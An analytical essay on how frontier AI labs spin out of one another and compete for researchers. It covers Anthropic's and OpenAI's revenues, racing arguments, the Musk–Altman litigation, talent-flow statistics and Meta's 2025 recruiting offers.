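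Firms that were strong in either technology or market know-how produced more spin-outs, but the effect was weaker for firms strong in both. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because engineers become frustrated when their employer invents something and won't sell it. The founders of Conner Peripherals, for example, came from Seagate and Miniscribe, which had developed a smaller drive but decided not to sell it.

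In the disk-drive industry, spin-outs from technically stronger firms had better technology themselves, and the difference lasted, but it was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, an extra 0.1 in the parent's score went with an extra 0.015 in the spin-out's. The difference in market know-how was clearer. A third of the spin-outs from pioneering firms were pioneers too, compared with about 7% of the others. Spin-outs were also more likely to survive than any other kind of new entrant, including ventures backed by an existing disk-drive maker.

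*Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005) used data on every company that entered the laser industry up to 1994, and also found that inherited knowledge shaped what spin-outs were like when they started. It is less certain whether spin-outs inherit success in the same way. Klepper and Thompson cite another study of disk drives in which spin-outs from technically better firms did not survive longer, and they report that better laser companies did not have better-performing spin-outs.

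### Anthropic and OpenAI as rivals

Anthropic has become a serious rival to OpenAI and may now be the larger business. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2026 figure is less certain because a US prospectus must include audited full-year accounts but may include unaudited part-year figures.

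OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It said in March 2026 that it was earning $2 billion a month. In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI was telling investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, and this figure is unaudited. Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion three weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report.

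Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion, which is well ahead of OpenAI on the Reuters figure and about level on the Axios one. But the two companies count some sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through certain cloud marketplaces, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI would report $80. This accounting difference would have to make up about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to bring the $68 billion down to $50 billion.

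Profits are even harder to compare. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from the rising value of notes that convert into its shares, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Its operating loss, which excludes the change in the notes' value, was $693 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter.

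Rankings of the labs' models depend on the test and change with new releases, so customer spending is a rough substitute for them. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them could move some of their work to another company's model. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for investors. AI Central reported that OpenAI found it harder to raise money in the autumn because institutions were preparing for Anthropic's listing, though shares in AI companies were also falling at the time.

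Anthropic relied on other companies as well as its founders' experience to reach this position. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and that all three resell its models. Founders in the older industries could likewise rarely pay for a new company themselves and often turned to suppliers or customers. Microsoft, already a large owner of OpenAI, agreed to buy Anthropic shares when the company listed, so the two rivals share a backer.

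### How alike the two companies are

Founders bring methods from their former labs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI systems with people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used this form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for Claude. Both companies also rely on scale to improve their models, sell a chat assistant by subscription, charge developers by use and make tools that write software.

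A common origin can't fully explain why the labs make similar products. Google, Meta and Chinese developers such as Moonshot did not split off from OpenAI, but they also make chat assistants with similar methods. The transformer came from a Google paper that anyone could read. Once ChatGPT had shown that people wanted a chat assistant, most companies with the money and skill would probably have built one.

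The economic studies suggest that a spin-out should share its parent's know-how but differ on the issues that made its founders leave. Anthropic, a spin-out of OpenAI, roughly fits this pattern. In 2022 its researchers published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, so people have to judge fewer of them. The two companies also limit the influence of ordinary shareholders in different ways, Anthropic through its trust and OpenAI through its nonprofit.

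Their businesses differ as well. Anthropic's prospectus contains no plan to sell advertising, Rijo notes, while OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, suggests that OpenAI's consumer business may be an advantage. These differences are probably due more to competition than to the original split. ChatGPT was already widely known when Claude came out, so selling to businesses was an easier way for Anthropic to enter the market.

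Other founders, such as Yann LeCun and David Silver, have moved further from their old employers' methods. So far, though, the spin-outs with the most revenue have kept to the usual methods.

### Whether a safety-minded lab speeds up the race

Critics of Anthropic argue that a lab founded to make AI safer is still one more competitor. When a rival is close behind, a lab has less time to test a model before releasing it. A lab with a reputation for caution may also attract researchers who would otherwise refuse to work on making AI more powerful.

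Anthropic replied in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay. The company expects powerful AI to arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part, and would rather have safety-minded developers at the frontier than leave it to others. It also argues that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work with those models. Amodei adds that a successful lab can lead its rivals to adopt better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within a year, though government pressure may also have influenced them.

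Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, partly because it did not want to speed up the field. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. That November, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks, and the result was ChatGPT. If the rumours prompted the launch, Claude sped up the field even though Anthropic had not released it.

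That account relies on people who worked at OpenAI, and rumours about Anthropic were probably not the only reason for the launch. Google also had an unreleased chatbot, so something like ChatGPT would likely have appeared fairly soon anyway. Still, the episode shows why restraint by one lab may not be enough, since OpenAI was reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a similar problem mathematically. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger can increase with the number of teams, how much they dislike the idea of a rival winning, and how much they know about each other's progress. A spin-out could increase all three, since it adds a team, may begin with a quarrel, and is staffed by people who know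 the other lab. However, the model leaves out the benefit Anthropic claims to provide, because its teams don't learn safer methods from each other.

Critics also point out that any lab can say powerful AI is coming anyway. Altman said much the same about Google in 2015, before he and Musk started OpenAI. Each new lab may be right that it can't stop the others, but together they create the race that each treats as inevitable. Anthropic's argument was stronger in 2021, when it was too small to have much effect on the industry's pace. Its revenue is now at least close to OpenAI's and it helps set that pace, and Amodei has called for the labs to slow down together.

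### Personal quarrels in court and in business

The longest quarrel is between Musk and Altman. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case that June, and sued again in federal court in August. He accused OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund, and eventually sought $150 billion. OpenAI said he was trying to harm a competitor of xAI, which he was running by then.

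In May 2026 a jury rejected the case because Musk had sued too late, a finding that *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) also mentions. The law gives people a limited time to sue, usually starting when they knew or should have known about the harm. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019, five years before Musk's first suit. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises, so each side can still believe it was right. xAI has separately sued OpenAI over trade secrets.

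The quarrel then affected customers of Cursor, the programming tool that SpaceX had agreed in June 2026 to buy with its own shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Cursor let programmers use OpenAI's models. Its contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and on 28 August OpenAI announced that it would cancel. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and to give Cursor no new models in the meantime.

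A lab might have done this without a personal quarrel, because labs don't like supplying a product that a rival owns. In June 2025 Anthropic cut back access to Claude for another programming tool, Windsurf, when OpenAI was reported to be buying it, and Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The Cursor case was unusual because OpenAI gave the past conduct of one man's companies as its main reason.

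OpenAI then reversed its decision. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, now called Grok Build, will keep OpenAI's models and get the newest ones, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company has disclosed the price.

OpenAI has not explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would rent its data centres. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If those guesses are right, financial interests ended a seemingly personal dispute in three months, although Musk and Altman don't seem to have made peace.

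### Why a handful of labs cannot show cause

Agarwal and colleagues could compare 40 spin-outs with more than a hundred other new firms that made the same product, including firms that failed. Five frontier labs are too few for such a comparison. Anthropic and xAI had founders from other labs, but they also differ from Google DeepMind and Meta's lab in age, money and ownership. If Anthropic grows faster than Meta's lab, its founders' time at OpenAI is only one of many possible reasons.

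The cases also affect one another. Several share researchers and investors, and ChatGPT's success helped every company that sells a chatbot. Counting only frontier labs leaves out spin-outs that didn't last, such as Inflection. The 29 young labs that The Economist counted would make a better sample if someone recorded where all their founders had worked and followed the failures as well as the successes, but most of these labs are still too young to judge by their results.

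## How many researchers move, and in which direction

Founders are a small share of the people who move between labs. Most are employees who never make the news, and the labs don't publish how many of them come and go. Outsiders estimate the numbers from online career profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, where people list their employers, job titles and dates. A firm that collects millions of profiles can count how many people moved from one company to another in a given year. These counts are inexact because people write their own profiles, and some update them months late or never.

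### Arrivals and departures

The most recent count of research staff is by Zeki Data, the British firm that tracked 20,900 people at ten companies. According to Nolan, Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title some labs give to most of the people who build their models. It left out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a customer-facing or non-technical job.

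Zeki's data show that Google DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. DeepMind's latest figure can cover only part of the quarter, because Zeki compiled the data in August. Departures may also show up late, because researchers on garden leave are still on their old lab's payroll.

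DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures could have fallen from 12 to 2 without any more people leaving, because the ratio also falls when a lab hires less. For example, a lab of 1,000 researchers that loses 50 a year, or 5%, has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 600 people and 2 to 1 if it hires only 100.

Across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind made 49% of the sector's research and engineering hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% of them three years later, probably in part because it hired fewer people. A company's share can also shrink when others hire more, and Zeki found that hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year. If hiring in the region grew at that rate, 100 hires in the first period would have become about 186 three years later, and DeepMind's part would have fallen from 49 to about 35.

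Growth is also a large part of why the younger labs have high ratios. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering headcount at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. At 152% growth, Anthropic would go from 100 researchers to 252 in a year. If it hired 22 people for each one it lost, it gained a net 21 per departure, so a net gain of 152 implies about 7 departures. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures per 100 researchers (97 divided by 4.7). These estimates are rough, because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years while the ratios are for 2025 alone, but they suggest that OpenAI lost a larger share of its researchers than Anthropic did.

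Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and 40% elsewhere. Meta took nearly as many as Anthropic despite its much lower ratio of hires to departures, so it was evidently both hiring and losing many people.

Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year specialized in language models and systems that handle images and sound as well as text, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, which is true of the percentages but probably not of the number of people. At two arrivals per departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 of these specialists, and 200 joiners about 31.

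The AlphaFold team's losses look heavier, though they may not be far from normal. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 authors named on the 2021 AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind, or 45% in about five years. The American venture investor SignalFire reported in *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) that only a little over half of engineers at major technology companies stay for four years. But the AlphaFold authors were not new recruits in 2021, and settled employees tend to leave more slowly, so the loss may still be somewhat high.

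DeepMind had also moved most of the authors to other projects, including Gemini, in the year before July 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Internal moves like these can break up a team but don't appear in counts of arrivals and departures.

### How long people stay

A few months earlier, SignalFire (2025) had calculated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These widely repeated figures are based on LinkedIn profiles from 2023 and 2024 and exclude xAI, which was too new. The Meta figure covers the whole company because Meta's AI staff have no separate company page on LinkedIn. SignalFire promotes its data to startups as a reason to accept its investment, so it has some incentive to publish striking numbers.

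Only people who joined by the end of 2022 could complete two years by the end of 2024. Anthropic's 80% therefore describes people who joined in its first two years, when it was small, so its two-point lead over DeepMind could be due to a handful of people. The gap between those two labs and OpenAI is more credible. The measure also excludes departures after the second year, so the loss of a veteran such as John Jumper would not lower DeepMind's score.

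If the same share of people leaves every year, SignalFire's two-year retention rates of 80% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI mean that about 11% and 18% leave annually. These rates are reasonably close to the 7 and 21 per hundred that Zeki's figures imply, even though SignalFire counted all employees and Zeki only technical staff. In both datasets, OpenAI loses a much larger share of its people than Anthropic does.

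SignalFire's second report, from August 2025, fits less well. It said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were hiring engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them. For Meta this is close to Zeki's 3 to 1. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports two arrivals at Meta for each departure, and warns that the startups' short histories and small headcounts make their retention hard to assess. For Anthropic, however, SignalFire's ratio of at most 3 is far below Zeki's 22. A company that hires three people for each one it loses and still grows by 152% in a year would have to lose 76 people for every 100 it started with, which is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own retention figure. SignalFire counted ordinary software and data engineers and Zeki counted research staff, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

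SignalFire claimed in May 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic, but left out the comparison. A quick reader could mistake that for a statement about what a typical OpenAI engineer would do.

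The figures appear to be simple counts of people, since SignalFire says that some of the gap is expected given DeepMind's larger team. Raw counts favour the smaller lab. Suppose 80 people leave a lab of 3,000 for a lab of 1,000, and 10 go the other way. The ratio is 8 to 1, but the 80 are about 2.7% of the larger lab and the 10 are 1% of the smaller one, so someone at the larger lab was only about 2.7 times as likely to make the move. Even that difference reflects job openings as well as preference, because a lab that is more than doubling each year has many more jobs to offer.

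Moves between rival labs are a limited part of each lab's hiring. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software work, ranks the employers that Anthropic recruits from, with Google first, Meta second and the payments company Stripe third. The others on the list are Microsoft, Amazon and the data company Databricks, but not OpenAI. The equivalent list for OpenAI also starts with Google and Meta, followed by Apple. Statsig, a startup OpenAI bought, ranks fifth, which shows how one acquisition can alter the apparent flow of individuals.

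SignalFire's retention figures predate Meta's 2025 hiring campaign and the latest departures from DeepMind. SignalFire (2026) did not update the ranking, but it finds that the labs' staffing has come to resemble that of large technology companies, with 9.2% of employees in recruiting and human resources, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in legal work. At the large companies, about 9% of engineers leave each year, compared with about 13% of people in sales and design. A lab that hires a big sales force could therefore have lower overall retention even if its researchers leave no more often than before.

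### The wider market for AI workers

Zeki and SignalFire cover a few labs over a few years. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 23,596 companies listed on stock exchanges in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It compares AI workers with other workers, so it can help show whether the movement of AI workers is unusual.

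Li and colleagues started with about 535 million job records from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles career profiles. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. The terms include "machine learning" and "neural network" but also "semiconductor", "virtual reality" and "logistic regression" (a standard statistical method), so many people in these jobs would not count as researchers at a frontier lab.

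Li and colleagues recorded a move when someone's next job was at a different company, and dated it to the year the new job began. They counted it as an AI move if the job the person left was AI-related. For each year, they drew a directed, weighted graph in which each company is a point and an arrow runs from company A to company B if anyone moved from A to B. The arrow's weight is the number of people who made that move. Moves from B to A have a separate arrow.

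They scored each company's position in the network with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised to rank web pages. The score of company *i* is

*P*ᵢ = 0.15/*N* + 0.85 × Σⱼ *P*ⱼ × (*w*ⱼᵢ/*s*ⱼ)

where *N* is the number of companies, *w*ⱼᵢ is the number of people who moved from company *j* to company *i*, and *s*ⱼ is the total number who left company *j*. Every company gets a small fixed amount and then a part of the score of each company it hires from. If ten AI workers leave a company and eight of them join the same new employer, that employer gets 80% of 85%, or 68%, of the old company's score. A company thus ranks highly if it takes a large part of the people who leave other high-ranking companies. In 2022 the top five in the United States were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and the top ten also included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors.

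Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly past hiring predicts future hiring. In their model, a company that has already received *k* AI workers attracts the next one with a probability proportional to *k* raised to a power, the attachment exponent. With an exponent of 1, a company with ten times as many past hires is ten times as likely to get the next worker. In the United States, the exponent was 1.046 for AI workers, which makes that company about 11 times as likely, and 0.965 for other workers, which makes it about 9 times as likely. Big recruiters of AI workers therefore had a slightly growing advantage. Past hiring may not be the cause, because the estimate doesn't separate its effect from lasting differences in how attractive companies are to work for.

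AI hiring became more concentrated. Across the three regions, the top tenth of companies that hired any AI workers received 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers, the top tenth's share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring. Part of the increase may come from better data. Concentration looks low when most companies hire only one or two people. In Southeast Asia, for example, only eight companies received any AI workers in 2010, and each received the same number, which counts as perfect equality.

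The leading companies changed more often in AI than elsewhere. Li and colleagues defined the core of the network as the top tenth of companies by PageRank. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the companies in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% for other labor. These percentages don't measure how many workers stayed in their jobs.

Some of this turnover is probably noise. Companies with AI staff hired an average of only 1.65 AI workers a year from other companies in the data, compared with about 156 non-AI workers, so two or three hires could move a company into or out of the core. Turnover also depends on the rule for drawing arrows. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which also uses Revelio's records, draws an arrow between two companies if one has hired at least one AI worker from the other within the past five years. That network should change more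 slowly than one that counts only a single calendar year's hires.

Companies with better positions in the AI network were also worth slightly more. If a company's PageRank score (on a logarithmic scale) was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher, its enterprise value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after accounting for its assets and the size of its AI and non-AI workforce. Enterprise value is roughly the cost of buying all of a company's shares and taking on its debts, less its cash. In a smaller sample, the association shrank from 1.7% to 1.2% and was no longer statistically clear when Li and colleagues also accounted for the company's earlier value.

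Li and colleagues then looked at companies whose rank had jumped sharply between 2013 and 2019. These companies' values rose by about 10% relative to similar companies without a jump, with an uncertainty range of under 1% to about 21%. Neither result shows that hiring well-connected AI workers makes a company more valuable because, as they acknowledge, a company with good prospects may attract both workers and investors.

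The study is a poor guide to the frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, so a researcher who left Google for either drops out of the network. The study counts DeepMind's staff as Alphabet's. Its data also stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The departures of June 2026

Noam Shazeer announced on 18 June 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, less than two years after Google had paid to bring him back. Two days later John Jumper said he was going to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, soon followed him there. Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly said why he was leaving when Kahn (2026) wrote about their exits on 23 June in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*.

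Google's shares fell by more than 5% on the Monday after the announcements. Kahn links the fall to the departures, and investors may well have worried about them. But stock markets were falling around the world at about the same time, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the two researchers' departures.

The destinations fit Zeki's figures, in which Anthropic is the most common next employer for people leaving DeepMind. Axios notes that one prominent hire can lead to others, and the decisions of Jumper, Adler and Pritzel to leave the AlphaFold team were probably related. A lab can lose several people with the same rare experience within weeks, even if its yearly exit rate hardly changes.

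Lists of famous leavers are nevertheless a bad way to judge a lab, because researchers who stay rarely make the news and most new hires go unnoticed outside the lab. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one it lost that summer. It also published its best work for many years, which often made the researchers well known, so outsiders notice when they leave. An engineer who has spent four years on unpublished training methods at Anthropic could move to a rival without any news coverage.

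Such lists also tend to combine very different events. In the same month, Nvidia hired the team behind the startup Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, who co-wrote the transformer paper. Barret Zoph left OpenAI for the second time, about five months after returning from Thinking Machines Lab. Axios regards only the moves by Shazeer and Jumper as real defections from one lab to another. It describes the Essential AI hire as expected startup consolidation and Zoph's exit as unexplained.

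Maps of the industry can have the same bias. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) places OpenAI at the centre of a network of people and organisations, with more moves both to and from it than any other organisation. The network follows key individuals, and its links include investments and research collaborations as well as jobs. This makes it good evidence of where well-known founders and scientists have worked, but it can't show where most researchers go. Among people leaving DeepMind, OpenAI was only the third most common destination.

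Head counts have the opposite weakness, because they give a Nobel laureate the same weight as a recent graduate. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist until August, may not appear in its figures.

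## What draws researchers away and what holds them

Researchers rarely explain in public why they changed labs, and people who have just resigned have good reason to be polite. Most of the evidence on their motives comes from unnamed staff, recruiters and job offers. Researchers usually seem to have several motives for leaving. The three current and two former DeepMind employees whom Nolan interviewed mentioned cash from rivals, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and low morale.

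### Cash and shares

Microsoft reportedly hired about two dozen people from DeepMind. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Microsoft's competitive offers to top engineers include more than $400,000 in salary and nearly $2 million in shares on joining.

Shares in an unlisted lab can be worth far more than that. Anthropic's staff held options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and at 52 cents for options granted up to 2023, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. At the listing price of $83, each of those early options was worth $82.48. Someone who joined just before the listing, with options priced near $83, would gain only if the shares kept rising. Andrew Benson, who runs the private-share marketplace Hill, says joining early mattered more than being senior. Axios reports that some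 researchers have moved hoping to get shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing.

### Computing power and influence

A researcher with a new idea needs chips to test it, and a lab's leaders decide who gets them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a reprint of a Financial Times report from early 2026, says that OpenAI researchers applied to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused or received too few credits to find out whether an idea worked. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators felt neglected.

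Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, a model's ability to learn from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki reportedly thought OpenAI's existing approach to language models was more promising. Tworek said only that he wanted to do kinds of research that were hard to do at OpenAI.

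Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and that it included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be true, because the majority Chen described would include long-term research on language models, while many of the complaints concerned other kinds of work. People whose requests were refused are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people whose requests were granted. Still, higher pay would not have settled Tworek's dispute, since he wanted resources for a line of research that the chief scientist doubted.

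Recruiters know that researchers care about computing power. Zuckerberg reportedly told candidates in 2025 that they wouldn't have to worry about getting enough chips (TelecomLive, *Meta offering OpenAI researchers up to $300 million*). Founding a company gives researchers more influence over the direction of their work, but they have to raise the money for chips.

### Mission and the commercial turn

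Some researchers left because their lab had changed. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also made publishing harder, with a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Researchers build their reputations through papers, so these restrictions remove part of the reward for working there. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Zeki's founder noted that DeepMind's recruiting weakened at about the same time, but the lab was also reorganising around Gemini, so the effect of the publication rules is hard to isolate.

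OpenAI had similar departures. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 and suggested that the company was favouring promotional research over impartial work. Andrea Vallone, who led its research on how models should behave, went to Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that she had the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment.

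Anthropic presents its mission as a reason to stay. In the summer of 2025 Dario Amodei said that several employees had turned down Meta and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". In his view, Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, which money can't buy. But Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion that March, and its listing later valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Employees couldn't have known that in 2025, but they could reasonably have expected their shares to rise, so their refusals don't show how much the mission mattered.

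Amodei has reportedly worried about people joining for the money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* relays a report that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Candidates can probably guess which answer Anthropic wants, so the question may reveal little about their motives.

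Safety concerns can also drive people out of a safety-minded lab. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that the company and its rivals were racing to build something they might not be able to control, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

### Meta's recruiting campaign of 2025

Meta was in a weak position in the summer of 2025. Its Llama 4 model had disappointed users, and only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper still worked there. Meta had just made a deal with the data company Scale AI that brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg listed the researchers he wanted and approached many of them himself. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, he visited some at home, sometimes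 with homemade soup.

The most famous figure for Meta's offers came from a rival, Sam Altman, who said on his brother's podcast in June that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even larger annual pay. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, as Tom's Hardware reported. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest", but did not deny that some offers were very large. In *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*, a repost of an article from The Verge, he says that these went to a very small number of senior people and that Altman was making counter-offers. Lucas Beyer, who joined Meta from OpenAI with two colleagues, wrote in a post quoted by Republic World (2025): "No, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news".

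Unnamed sources gave WIRED somewhat different terms for Meta's offers. OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* summarises them as up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. The sources said that Meta had made at least ten very high offers to OpenAI staff and that the first year's shares vested immediately. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such reports false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, which also gives a reported figure of $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple.

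The dispute may have been partly about wording. Shares that vest immediately are much like a signing bonus for the person who receives them, so Meta could truthfully deny paying a $100 million bonus while offering a package of that size. Bosworth's remarks and the WIRED report together make it likely that a few people had offers of around $100 million, and Beyer's denial shows that not every recruit did. None of these sources establishes what any particular person was paid.

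Several people turned Meta down, including Ilya Sutskever and an unnamed researcher whom Meta had approached about becoming chief scientist. Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab declined a package that could have reached $1.5 billion if he had received the highest bonuses and Meta's shares had risen exceptionally. He joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

Many others accepted. Fortune (2025) reported that Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren came from OpenAI in late June, days after Altman's boast. Mark Chen wrote an angry memo to OpenAI's staff. At least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly came from Anthropic. In July Zuckerberg named 11 key recruits in a memo announcing the new lab.

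Two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). At least eight people left the lab in its first two months, though TipRanks notes that most were Meta veterans rather than new recruits. Pang had left by August 2026, as had Yu, one of the 11 people in Zuckerberg's memo. Yu left to start a company, saying only that he had found a problem vital to humanity's future that few people were working on, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026).

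Tulloch announced in September that he was leaving Meta after less than a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had waited until the company launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models. By then Meta had found other recruits, including Luke Metz, a Thinking Machines founder who had returned to OpenAI before joining Meta in August. Fried (2026) confirmed the move in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

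These exits don't make the campaign a failure. In his 14 months at Meta, Yu helped set up a research group with Zuckerberg and Wang, and his team released a reasoning model, an image generator and a video generator. Meta may have got much of what it wanted from him. Nobody outside the company knows how much Meta paid him, or whether it would have built the same models without him.

### What a researcher gives up by leaving

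Suppose a lab grants a researcher 48,000 shares that vest over four years. Each share is worth $100 at the time, so the grant is worth $4.8 million. With a one-year cliff, no shares vest for the first twelve months. Then 12,000 vest at once, and another 1,000 vest each month after that.

After 18 months the researcher owns 18,000 shares and would lose the other 30,000 by leaving. If the share price has risen to $300, they would keep $5.4 million in stock and give up $9 million.

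A rival could compensate the researcher for the lost shares with $9 million in cash. If it pays in shares that vest evenly over four years, it has to offer more. The researcher would have earned the lost shares over the next 30 months, but only 30/48 of the new grant, or 62.5%, would vest in that time. The new grant would therefore have to be worth $14.4 million to leave the researcher no worse off after 30 months. Most of this cost comes from the rise in the share price, since the lost shares would have been worth only $3 million at the original price. If the researcher expects the old employer's shares to keep rising, the rival may have to pay even more.

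*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for the shares recruits gave up.

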